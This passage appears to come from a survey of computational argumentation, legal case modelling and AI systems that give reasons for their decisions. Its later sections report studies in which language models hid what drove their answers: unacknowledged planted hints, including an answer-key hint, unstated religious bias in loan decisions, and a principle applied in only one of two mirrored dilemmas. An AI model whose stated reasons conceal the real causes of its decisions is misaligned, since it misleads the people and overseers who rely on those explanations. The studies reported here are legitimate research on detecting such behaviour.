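| Evidential | A22 stands | A22 falls |
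| Deductive | A22 stands | A22 stands |

If every supporter is necessary, A22 falls when it loses any one of them, even though the termination problem remains unanswered. On the deductive reading, A22 stands whatever happens to its supporters, because no argument in the graph attacks it directly. The evidential reading gives the most sensible results in both columns. The second column is also realistic, because someone who favors machines that take carbon dioxide from the air can say that the termination problem affects only methods that reflect sunlight, and would then have to answer only A46.

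Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's own definition, which doesn't exactly match any of these readings, requires a supporting argument to establish one premise of its target. Someone can therefore accept the supporting argument and still reject the target because of another premise.

Once A48 and A49 are gone, both remaining supports rely on the premise that a possible catastrophe makes deployment wrong. Refuting that premise would disable both supports, and on the evidential reading A22 would no longer be accepted, while A45 and A46 still would be. A recursive framework can represent this as an attack on the two supports. Betz and Cacean's map omits the premise, so it cannot be attacked there.

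### Can added premises prove any link?

An analyst can make almost any link hold by adding a suitable premise. Adding "if A's conclusion is true, so is B's premise" makes A support B, and adding "A's conclusion and B's premises are not all true" makes A attack B. For example, the premise "if mitigation is irreversible, climate engineering is wrong" makes A50 support A22, although A50 was meant to undermine A22. A proved link may therefore reflect the analyst's choice of premises more than the debate itself.

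Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's answer is a set of standards for choosing premises. Following the principle of charity, which they take from the philosopher Donald Davidson, they look for a formalisation that makes the argument valid, with consistent premises and none that are superfluous. The analyst revises the formulas until each argument meets these standards and plays its intended role in the debate. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this procedure computational hermeneutics. Software makes it practical because testing a candidate formalisation by hand would take far longer. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes its use on an argument for God's existence by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. The analysis went through seven series of revisions, with different premises and logics, before reaching the version judged most adequate.

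An added premise can be consistent and minimal but still absurd. The absurd premise that links A50 to A22 passes both tests because it contradicts nothing and the link fails without it. Its only flaw is that it is implausible, which a person has to judge. The premises added for the supports from A45 and A49 have the same form, leading directly from the supporter's conclusion to the premise of A22. They are more plausible, but the software did not establish that.

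A better sign is that the added premises are reused. The graph has seven links, counting the joint support as one, and three added premises, rather than one per link, are enough to prove them all. One is used for A45 and A46, another is used for A49 and the joint support, and the assumption that mitigation is not wrong is used for all three attacks. Reusing a premise does not make it true, but it makes the premise harder to tailor to a particular link.

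Charitable interpretation also requires conflicting readings when arguments oppose each other. Betz and Cacean's version of A49 is the charitable one, and A51 does not attack it. But reading A51 charitably means reading it as a successful objection, which requires A49 to contain the broader prohibition. An analyst therefore cannot be equally charitable to both, and the choice determines whether the graph has an arrow between them.

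The definitions cause a different problem if an argument's conclusion is a contradiction. Since a contradiction proves anything in classical logic, the argument attacks every other argument and supports every argument that has a premise. Requiring consistent premises prevents this, because they cannot validly lead to a contradictory conclusion. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller leave the requirement optional in their definitions, but in the case study they use Nitpick to check that the premises are consistent in arguments that have several. The check should include whatever is added to prove a link. For example, "mitigation is reversible" contradicts A50's conclusion, so adding it would "prove" that A50 supports anything. Their definition of attack also allows for a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything.

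An argument can both attack and support the same target, even without a contradiction. A51, formalised as "every intervention has unpredictable side effects", entails A49's premise that climate engineering has them, so by definition it supports A49. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller draw only the attack. People often argue this way, granting the facts but rejecting the principle. But a graph that treats A49 as a single node cannot show that the support and the attack concern different premises. The deductive reading of support gives an absurd result, because the derived attacks would make A51 attack itself.

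### Conflicts that bare nodes conceal

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had already found a reason to look inside the nodes when they studied variants of Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, which tries to prove in modal logic that a Godlike being exists. They first represented each variant as a network of abstract nodes and tested it for validity and consistency while adding and removing attacks and supports. They then replaced the nodes with formulas of a higher-order modal logic and repeated the tests. Some of the consistency results for the abstract networks no longer held. Inconsistencies can be hard to spot, as the one in Gödel's own axioms shows. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reproduces his manuscript and highlights the axioms that cause it.

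A simpler example from the climate debate has three sentences: "every irreversible intervention is wrong", "mitigation is irreversible" and "mitigation is not wrong". Any two are consistent, but all three cannot be true together. A prover can detect this only from the sentences' inner structure. If each sentence is a bare node, say p, q and r, the prover finds no inconsistency, so a graph of bare nodes contains this conflict only if someone has already noticed it and drawn it in.

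## Legal disputes: precedents, values and case outcomes

Researchers have tested models of argument on law since the 1980s because they can check the results against court decisions. In a legal dispute, two sides argue for opposite results, a judge chooses between them, and the judgment records the facts, the outcome and the reasons. The climate engineering graph can't be checked this way because no authority has decided that debate. A model of a legal dispute can fail by reaching a different ruling from the court, or by reaching the same ruling for reasons that no court would accept.

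Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, stress that predicting an outcome without giving reasons is not enough. The losing party has a right to know why they lost, and anyone preparing a case needs to know which reasons to present.

### Factors and precedents

Much of the early work concerned American trade secrets law, in which a company complains that a rival has misused its confidential information. An influential program called CATO described such cases with 26 factors, typical patterns of fact that each favour one side. Zhang and Ashley list all of them in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026). For example, one factor favours the plaintiff if the plaintiff took concrete security measures, and another favours the defendant if anyone could have learned the information by reverse engineering. *Thinking Longer, Not Always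 Smarter* (2025) reduces a decided case to its set of factors and the winning party.

Each factor supplies an argument for one side, and a precedent shows which arguments prevailed. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, an Alabama court noted that courts had protected information even though competitors could easily duplicate it. Collenette and colleagues interpret this as a preference for security measures over ease of duplication. The same preference decides a later case with the same two factors. If the later plaintiff had also disclosed the information to outsiders, the defendant could distinguish the precedent by arguing that it does not cover the new case.

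Precedents also help to settle whether a factor is present. In *Technicon v. Curtis 1000*, more than two thousand hours spent reproducing the information had not yielded a fully working product. The court held that the secret was not readily ascertainable, which gives later courts a rough threshold.

### Who owns a hunted fox?

In 1805 a New York court had to decide who owned a dead fox. Post had been hunting it with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson. The majority held that nobody owns a wild animal until they have physical possession of it, because otherwise ownership would be uncertain. The dissenting judge pointed out that foxes damage farms, so the public benefits if the law protects people who hunt them.

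A value-based framework, in which each argument promotes a value and each audience ranks the values, can represent *Pierson v. Post* with three arguments:

- **Pursuit** (free will): Post should have the fox, because he was chasing it and meant to take it.
- **Capture** (legal certainty): Post has no claim, because he had not caught the fox.
- **Farmers** (public benefit): Pursuit is enough, because protecting fox hunters protects farms.

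The capture argument attacks the pursuit argument, and the farmers argument attacks the capture argument. Nothing attacks the farmers argument, so without values it defeats the capture argument and Post wins. The majority ranked certainty highest, so for them the farmers argument failed to defeat the capture argument, and Pierson won. They could still accept that killing foxes is useful. For an audience that ranks public benefit above certainty, Post wins.

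A single ranking does not fit property law as a whole, though. In *Conti v. ASPCA*, Conti caught a parrot that had escaped from the ASPCA, an animal welfare society. The society took the parrot back, and the court ruled for the society. If certainty always came first, the court would have ruled for Conti, because he had caught the parrot just as Pierson had caught the fox.

### Rankings that depend on the situation

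*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2020) lets the ranking of values vary with the facts. Bertram Lomfeld, a lawyer and legal philosopher, supplied the theory of values, which has four basic values in two opposed pairs, freedom against security and utility against equality. Each basic value covers two more specific principles.

| Basic value | Principles |
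|---|---|
| Freedom | free will, responsibility |
| Security | stability, reliance |
| Utility | efficiency, gain |
| Equality | fairness, equity |

In this theory, a legal rule states that one principle outweighs another under certain conditions. For example, public health outweighs freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed. The rule needs no numerical weights and does not rank the two principles in other circumstances.

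The encoding uses LogiKEy, the method for building logics inside higher-order logic (HOL), and a logic that orders possible situations from worse to better. Roughly, one principle outweighs another if, for every situation that satisfies the second, there is a better one that satisfies the first. Benzmüller and colleagues had eight candidate definitions of preference and used Isabelle to find one that gives sensible results when principles combine. For example, if stability outweighs free will, stability together with reliance should also outweigh free will.

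Each principle is represented as a set of basic values belonging to one party. Stability combines security with utility, and responsibility combines freedom with equality. If both apply to the same party, all four basic values are present, and the program reports a value conflict. This conflict is not a logical contradiction, so the prover cannot derive every other statement from it.

Three of the rules concern the ownership of animals:

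| Situation | Preference |
|---|---|
| The animal is wild. | Stability for one party outweighs free will for the other. |
| The animal is domestic. | The owner's reliance and responsibility together outweigh stability for the finder. |
| The claimant owns the land and the other party acted out of malice. | Reliance and responsibility together outweigh stability. |

A ruling promotes a principle if the ruling is justified exactly when that principle is observed in some better situation. In the proof for Pierson, "possible" means true in some better situation.

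1. The fox is a wild animal, so stability for Pierson outweighs free will for Post.
2. Post pursued the fox and so intended to have it. A ruling for Post therefore promotes free will for Post.
3. Pierson captured the fox and so possessed it. A ruling for Pierson therefore promotes stability for Pierson.
4. The court must rule for one of them, so it is possible to observe at least one of these two principles.
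5. If it is possible to observe free will for Post, then by line 1 it is also possible to observe stability for Pierson. Either way, stability for Pierson is possible.
6. So the court should rule for Pierson.

Sledgehammer found this proof automatically, and Nitpick confirmed that the assumptions are consistent. The proof for the ASPCA uses the rule about domestic animals. The ASPCA had not stopped caring for Chester and relied on its ownership, and these two considerations outweigh the certainty from Conti's possession.

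### Which assumptions decide the case?

Benzmüller and colleagues also prove that Post should win, after changing two assumptions. First, they assume that a fox no longer roams free when a professional hunter is chasing it with hounds, so the rule about wild animals does not apply. Second, they add a rule that efficiency and free will together outweigh stability in such a hunt. A lawyer would call the first change distinguishing the precedent and the second overruling it. In a graph of arguments, the first attacks a premise of Pierson's argument and the second attacks the ranking of values. The prover confirms that each side's case is valid and consistent, but it does not determine which side should win.

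The outcomes therefore depend mostly on the rules about wild and domestic animals and on the decision about which rule covers the facts. Both rules restate what the courts held in the cases the model is supposed to explain. The definition of "promotes" also came from repeated testing on these cases. The proofs are useful for showing that the courts' stated reasons are enough for their rulings, but they are not evidence that the model could predict a new ruling. To test that, someone would have to settle the rules first and then apply them to a dispute that was not used to write them.

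The rules are also ordinary implications without built-in exceptions. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model must handle rules that conflict with or overrule one another, and they plan to add defeasible conditionals.

### A model of the right to a fair trial

A group at the University of Liverpool has tested its models on many more cases. Collenette and colleagues modelled Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, as an abstract dialectical framework, in which each node has its own acceptance condition.

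The nodes come from the Court's own guides to Article 6, not from individual judgments. The verdict is at the top, with five issues below it: whether the applicant is a victim, whether the application is admissible, whether the proceedings were fair and public, whether the national court presumed innocence, and whether the applicant had certain minimum rights. The issues divide into factors, which lead to 35 yes-or-no questions for the user. For example, the proceedings count as fair and public only if they pass six tests, including reasonable length, an impartial court and "equality of arms" (a fair balance between the parties).

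The method can also turn precedents into acceptance conditions. A simplified node for whether information deserves protection as a trade secret might have three rules in order of priority:

1. Accept if the plaintiff took security measures.
2. Reject if competitors could easily duplicate the information.
3. Otherwise reject, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

The first rule ranks above the second because of *Mason*. If a later court reversed that preference, a programmer would swap the two rules and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Rules in different nodes cannot conflict, because each node depends only on those directly below it.

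This structure avoids most of the difficulties from earlier sections. The graph is a tree, so the user's answers determine every other node, and all the standard semantics give the same result. Most of the conditions in the Article 6 model require everything below them to hold. The model's accuracy therefore depends on whether it contains the right checklist and whether people have filled it in correctly. It provides no evidence about how to handle arguments that attack each other in a cycle.

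### What the 97% measures

Collenette and colleagues tested the model on 40 cases and report an accuracy of 97%. Ten of the cases came from a test of an earlier version, and the model classified all of them correctly. The other 30 were new, split evenly between violations and non-violations, and the model misclassified one. *Khanustaranov v. Russia* appears in both sets, so there were 39 different cases.

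The error came from *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. Whoever entered the facts had recorded that the government caused no unreasonable delays. Without that entry, the model would have found the violation. The printed explanation made the error easy to trace, which is an advantage over a statistical predictor.

For comparison, Collenette and colleagues cite a machine-learning system that classified 84% of 80 Article 6 cases correctly. They also cite JURI Says, a program that forecasts new rulings, which was right only 55.9% of the time over the year to February 2022. But these systems work from text, while researchers transcribed the Article 6 model's factors by hand from decided cases. The paper reports no attempt to hide the outcomes from those researchers, and a finding in the judgment that the proceedings took too long, for example, almost determines the verdict.

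The model also defaults to finding no violation unless a factor indicates one. This default gave the correct result in all 15 new cases without a violation. The 15 cases with a violation were a harder test, and the model detected 14 of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 68% to almost 100%.

### From the facts to the factors

The Liverpool group's later experiments suggest that the hard step comes before the model starts. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) paid 41 final-year students of computer science or law to read the facts of Article 6 cases and say whether the Court had found a violation. The students were right 51% of the time, although always answering "violation" would have scored 60%.

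About half the students had first studied a model of Article 6. They worked faster than the rest but scored about the same (51.4% against 50.9%). They only had to state the outcome, so they may not have gone through the model's factors one by one, and experienced human rights lawyers might do much better. Even so, knowing which factors matter did not help these students see whether the factors were present.

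Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) tried to automate this step in a companion study, *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*. Their revised model had 18 intermediate factors and 34 more specific ones below its five issues. They then had 27 law students label 695 cases by reading the Court's legal reasoning, where the factors are easiest to find. The students reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of about 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

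Mumford and colleagues next trained a small language model for each node, using only the facts of each case. Average accuracy was 81% for the five issues and 88% for the 34 specific factors, compared with 79% and 90% from always choosing the more common label. Accuracy is a poor measure when most factors are absent from most cases, and other measures show that the models had learned something. But the models predicted only whether a factor was relevant, not whether the state had met the requirement, so even perfect predictions would not have determined the verdict.

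Newer language models make it cheaper to label cases. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, had GPT-5.4-mini code 1,000 Article 6 decisions for 45 yes-or-no features, such as problems with delay or legal counsel. They then fitted a weighted sum of these features to the Court's rulings. When one violation and one non-violation are chosen at random, the weighted sum ranks the violation as more likely about 71% of the time, which is well above chance but leaves much of the Court's reasoning unexplained. This may be partly because a weighted sum, unlike an acceptance condition, cannot express exceptions such as "a delay does not count if the applicant caused it".

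Zhang and Ashley report much better results, but they tested on passages of two to four sentences that language models had written to express a particular factor. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of three other, small language models detected all 26 trade secret factors almost perfectly. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well. In a real judgment, the evidence for a factor may be spread over many pages, and the parties may dispute what it shows.

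### Terms that the rules leave open

At the lowest level of the Article 6 model, the user must answer some questions that lawyers argue about, such as whether there was equality of arms and whether the proceedings took a reasonable time. Legal theorists call such terms open-textured because no rule settles in advance everything they cover. The revised model divides equality of arms into a fair balance in presenting the case and access to the evidence, but "fair balance" is open-textured too. Dividing terms further helps only as far as precedents supply something more definite, like the two thousand hours in *Technicon*.

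LogiKEy has the same trouble with statutes. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, encoded sample provisions of the EU's AI Act, and Isabelle's tools reasoned correctly about its prohibitions and about duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. But the Act allows the police to use real-time biometric identification in public only where "strictly necessary" for certain purposes. Lawniczak suggests using fuzzy logic for such phrases, but the experiments did not include it. Someone would still have to choose a degree of necessity, and two lawyers could reasonably choose different ones.

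### Predicting a ruling and justifying it

A model's reasoning can be good or bad whether or not it predicts the court's ruling correctly. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) assessed both the predictions and the reasoning of GPT-5.4 on 22 recent cases about freedom of expression. The model always received the facts, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. In one setting it had only basic instructions for using them. In another it also received an expert's description of the four steps the Court follows, which include checking whether the state's interference was lawful and proportionate.

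Three law students rated how thoroughly the model dealt with each step. The expert's instructions raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, while accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also score 77%. Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for assessing the reasoning, though 22 cases are too few to show that better reasoning makes predictions worse. Language models' ratings agreed only weakly with the students', so they were a poor substitute too.

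Explaining a prediction afterwards does not make it a justification. Some programs extract the passages that most influenced their prediction, but *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports that lawyers reject such extracts as explanations of the Strasbourg court's rulings.

The Article 6 model does better, because its explanation consists of the steps that produced the verdict, in terms that lawyers use. However, it justifies the verdict only relative to the user's answers. If a government argues that the applicant caused the delays and the user disagrees, the explanation will attribute unreasonable delays to the government without including its argument or a reason for rejecting it. The wild animal model represents both sides' arguments, but someone had to write each of them by hand. A system that justified rulings to the losing side would need the coverage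 of the Article 6 model and opposing arguments like those in the wild animal model.

### Costs and practical use

Building the Article 6 model from official guides saved the work of analysing hundreds of precedents, but someone still has to enter the factors for every new case. The law students could label six to ten cases an hour only because they skipped the facts and ignored the 34 most specific factors, which had proved too demanding in a pilot study. Collenette and colleagues reply that someone has to write up the facts for a machine-learning system too, and that a judge's staff could answer the questions instead.

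The group's most practical tool assesses admissibility, the formal conditions an application must meet before the Court considers its substance. The Court rejects about 90% of applications at this stage, so warning applicants in advance could save a great deal of work. The tool asks questions one at a time and explains any recommendation not to apply. Three human rights lawyers tried a first version and 14 tried a later one. Most found it useful and thought its explanations justified its recommendations, though one asked for references to the leading cases. The surveys recorded the lawyers' opinions but did not check the recommendations against the Court's decisions.

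The tool also shows why such models need maintenance. One of its questions is whether the applicant applied within six months of the final national decision, but the limit was reduced to four months in February 2022. Once someone notices the change, they can correct the tool by rewording a few questions, whereas a system trained on old decisions would have few examples of the new rule.

Collenette and colleagues do not report that the Strasbourg court or any other public body uses either tool. The clearest practical application they describe is a commercial project with the law firm Weightmans, in which the group used the same method to model claims by workers who blame their employers for hearing loss. The firm won a legal technology award for the work in 2019. *Tackling the Backlog*, by Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues, has since described a tool that helps people complete court forms correctly.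 The rules for that task are mostly definite, and a mistake is much easier to put right than a wrong ruling.

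## Giving reasons for an action: what normative communication requires

A court must give reasons for ruling against someone, however the judge first came to favour the other side. In their research manifesto *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose a similar standard for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars and medical assistants. They aim for normative communication, in which machines give moral and legal reasons for an action and people can contest those reasons.

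### Justifying an action afterwards

The manifesto's central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People often act on intuition and find reasons for the action afterwards.
2. Law and morality can ignore what first moved a person, as long as the action and the reasons given for it comply with shared standards.
3. The output of an opaque AI system resembles an intuition.
4. So people can govern such a system through the reasons it gives, without making its inner workings transparent.

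The first premise comes from moral psychology, particularly Jonathan Haidt's work on intuitive moral judgement and Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. It is fairly safe because it requires only that people often act on intuition and give reasons afterwards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld call giving such reasons the social reasoning model. They consider it essential in a society with many moral outlooks because shared reasons keep that society's moral and legal order coherent.

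The philosophers Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls describe procedures for working out which reasons are acceptable. For Habermas, reasonable agents can give others socially acceptable reasons for their actions, and people test those reasons in open discussion. In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. In his overlapping consensus, people with different outlooks support the same rules, each for their own reasons. None of these procedures requires a single correct moral theory, so a machine could appeal to consequences, duties or virtues. The manifesto treats democratic law as the practical form of such procedures and expects regulators to supply the machine's rules.

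The second premise holds for many norms, but not for those that concern motives. A higher court will overturn a bribed judge's ruling even if the written reasons are excellent. In many countries, an employer who dismisses a worker for being pregnant but cites lateness breaks the law, even if the worker really was late. Reasons given afterwards cannot show compliance with such norms unless they are also the real reasons.

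### The governor

Benzmüller and Lomfeld propose an "ethico-legal governor", a separate program that checks an opaque AI system's actions, like the one LogiKEy's developers want. It searches the encoded laws and moral rules for a justification of each action the system proposes. It may reconstruct the system's own reasoning or find a different argument for the same action. They also consider using a second neural network to produce the reasons. That network would be opaque too, but they see this as less of a problem if its reasons consistently comply with the standards.

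A governor that accepts any justification would be too permissive. The competent patient's case has one preferred extension for treating and one against, so the governor could justify whichever action the system proposed, and a hidden bias could decide every such case. To prevent this, the governor's designers could require an argument that belongs to every extension, or fix the ranking of values in advance.

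The symbolic reasoning tools have advanced furthest of the manifesto's seven planned modules. Benzmüller (2023), in *Is HOL (as a metalogic) all we need for flexible normative reasoning?*, reports that LogiKEy supports various state-of-the-art logics of norms, but leaves open whether there are others it cannot support. Part of the module on values also exists, in the encoding of Lomfeld's theory that Benzmüller and colleagues applied to the fox and the parrot. There appears to be no published version of the second neural network, the cloud service for hosting regulators' rules, or the planned experiment on the social reasoning model.

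*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), by another group, develops a similar architecture in more detail. A moral module uses a partly ranked set of reasons to determine which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which contains the original AI system, chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else. A moral advisor, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, can correct the reasons.

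Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a therapy chatbot. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The chatbot's only applicable reason is to protect private data, including the patient's location, so it does nothing. The moral advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds this reason and ranks it above privacy. The next time, the patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene. The reason to report now conflicts with the reason to follow the patient's wishes. The moral module has no ranking between these two reasons, so it permits both options, and the decision module chooses one.

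In this design, reasons limit the action before it happens as well as justifying it afterwards. But when the ranking does not settle a conflict, the opaque system chooses the action. The moral module can then explain why the action was permissible, but not why the system chose it over the alternative. Two proof-of-concept programs exist, but the group is still developing the full system and has not yet tested the quality of the justifications.

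### Contesting a decision through its graph

An explanation can be true and still give people no way to challenge a decision. Suppose a hospital's machine recommends treating the confused patient "because fever has left the patient confused". A sister who disagrees cannot tell from this which objections the machine took into account. If she has the argument graph, she can point to the argument or attack she disputes, or add a new one, and the machine can recompute the result.

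Take the version of the case in which the refusal (b) is a plain fact that attacks the argument for treatment (a), and the confusion (c) disables that attack. A short dialogue might go as follows:

1. The sister objects that the patient refused. The machine shows that the graph already contains b and that c disables its attack, so the recommendation stands.
2. She accepts that the patient is confused, but produces a statement that the patient signed last year, when well, refusing this treatment (j). This adds a new attack on a. The confusion does not affect it, because the patient was not confused last year.
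3. The doctor reads the statement and finds that it covers only incurable illness (i), which this is not. This disables j's attack without casting doubt on the statement.

| After step | Accepted arguments | Attack on treatment in force | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | none | treat |
| 2 | b, c, j | from j | do not treat |
| 3 | a, b, c, i, j | none | treat |

The recommendation changes twice, although the patient is confused throughout. The sister could not have learned from the original explanation that a signed statement mattered. However, the software cannot verify that the statement is genuine, so the hospital still has to decide which arguments to admit.

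A common alternative is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that these explanations are less suited to contesting a decision than to getting a better result next time. People can contest a decision on different grounds, which may call for different counterfactuals, and the decision-maker's interests conflict with theirs. An argument graph can provide counterfactuals too. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) describes how to find changes in argument strength that would alter the result, and reports that this is feasible on fairly small graphs.

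A successful challenge may correct only the present case or later cases too. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) calls these local and global contestability. After the sister's challenge, for example, the hospital could make the machine ask about signed statements in every case. A global correction can also spread a mistake to later cases, so someone with authority, like GRACE's moral advisor, should approve it.

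*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using argumentation to support people's decisions without recommending a single option. The system would present competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each. The family would see from the start the case for respecting the refusal, so they would not have to raise it as an objection.

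### Do stated reasons match what determined the answer?

When software computes a recommendation from a graph, the graph shows how it reached the result. An explanation that a language model writes after deciding may not show how it decided. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions the hint when it changes the answer.

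In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Its written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% for the unauthorised-access hint but only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before.

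These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same responses gave an average of 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while an earlier study had found 39%, perhaps partly because its hints were less explicit. More strikingly, a rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A family that saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

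Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found unstated influences in simulated decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They changed one feature of an application at a time and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model cited that feature as a reason. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In cases where religion had changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited it. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected the first, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the second, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts.

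### Is compliance enough?

Benzmüller and Lomfeld could reply to such findings that the family wants to know whether treating the patient is justified, and that a sound argument from acceptable premises settles this whatever happened inside the machine. They could add that people's explanations of their own actions are often incomplete or made up afterwards. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) considers similar replies and concludes that the evidence often supports the weaker claim that models can predict decisions or produce rationales for them.

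The reply is convincing for a single action but fails for the two loan decisions. Each decision cites a legitimate financial reason, so a governor that checked them one at a time could approve both. The bias appears only when someone compares similar applications. Lending rules often forbid religious discrimination, so the hidden cause here itself breaches the standards.

The reply also fails when people need to know what the machine will do next. If a doctor says that a confused refusal does not count, colleagues expect the same decision about the next confused patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations support such expectations. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted each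 model's answer to a slightly different question, first without its explanation and then with it. The 7,000 pairs of questions covered health, business and ethics.

The explanations made every model easier to predict, providing between 11% and 37% of the improvement needed for perfect accuracy. They also helped more than explanations that other models had written for the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the improvement was only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes. Across all the topics, all five predictors were wrong after reading between 5% and 15% of the explanations.

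In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures when the number of deaths is equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Either choice might be defensible by itself, but the principle applies to both cases and GPT-5.2 followed it in only one.

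An explanation written after the answer can still be informative. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that both people and language models predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions better when they saw its explanations. For the language models, explanations written afterwards helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. The study used factual yes-or-no questions, so the result may not carry over to moral dilemmas.

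One remedy is to make the action depend on the reasons, as GRACE does. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions earlier findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot perform the task without it. Reasoning before acting can also reduce the gap between what a model judges right and what it does. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested open models in 248 scenarios that pressured them to act against their own moral judgement. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes did so, but their choices moved back towards their judgement when they reasoned about the stakes before choosing. The tests detected no such gap in three other models.

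However, the reasoning followed whatever rule the scenario stated. OLMo-3 moved towards the rule about as strongly even when following it would harm an absent third party, while the effect on Llama-3.1 shrank to about a seventh of its size. Making a machine act on its reasons therefore protects people only if the rules it is given protect them.

### Who stands behind the reasons?

The third premise compares a machine's output to a person's intuition, but a person who gives reasons for an intuition also takes responsibility for them. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that this difference is decisive. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim is an action that commits the speaker to defending it and to behaving accordingly. Their argument runs as follows:

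1. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make such a commitment.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
3. So a machine cannot make claims, and its outputs alone give people no reason to believe or do anything.

Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as one might from a measuring instrument. But the parrot has not committed itself to the claim that the object is coloured, or that it is not green. For Sparrow and Flenady, AI outputs have the same status until a person vouches for them. That person does not always need to know how the machine works, since a good record over time may be enough. But if the output proves wrong, "the machine said so" is only an excuse, and that person is still responsible. A community can also always decide later that it was wrong to rely on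 the machine.

Many philosophers accept the second premise. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by arguing that responsibility requires the capacity for remorse and punishment, and that nobody could tell whether a machine really felt either. They admit that this defence is controversial, but their main argument depends only on the premise.

If they are right, the manifesto's most ambitious hope fails, because giving reasons would not bring machines closer to being full moral and legal agents. The governor could still be used, provided that people answer for what it contains. Regulators can answer for the rules they write, a nurse for the report that the patient is confused, and the hospital for the claim that a confused refusal does not count. Anyone can check the calculation that leads from these arguments to the recommendation. Vouching that the graph is complete is harder, since one missing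 argument, such as the signed statement, can reverse the result. If a language model wrote the arguments, a person would have to adopt each of them first.

### Fluent reasons and trust

People may also trust a machine because its reasons sound good. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people rated language models' advice on real moral dilemmas higher than advice from professional ethicists. The advice may have been better, but people can't reliably judge its quality by how polished the moral language is.

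In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. A language model classified the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. It placed 86% in the two highest stages, compared with about 20% for people. Even the smallest model mostly gave reasons from these stages, and each model's style barely changed between dilemmas. Some models also gave higher-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage better. That finding is less secure, because people can choose the same action for reasons at different stages.

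A model can reach the correct verdict for different reasons from the ones people would give. In an example from *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), someone offers an excuse involving a stolen car for not doing a duty at a toll booth. People and models all reject it, but most people call the excuse irrelevant to the duty, while the models object that the conduct is morally wrong. The verdict alone doesn't reveal this difference, which could matter if an excuse were irrelevant but nobody had done anything wrong.

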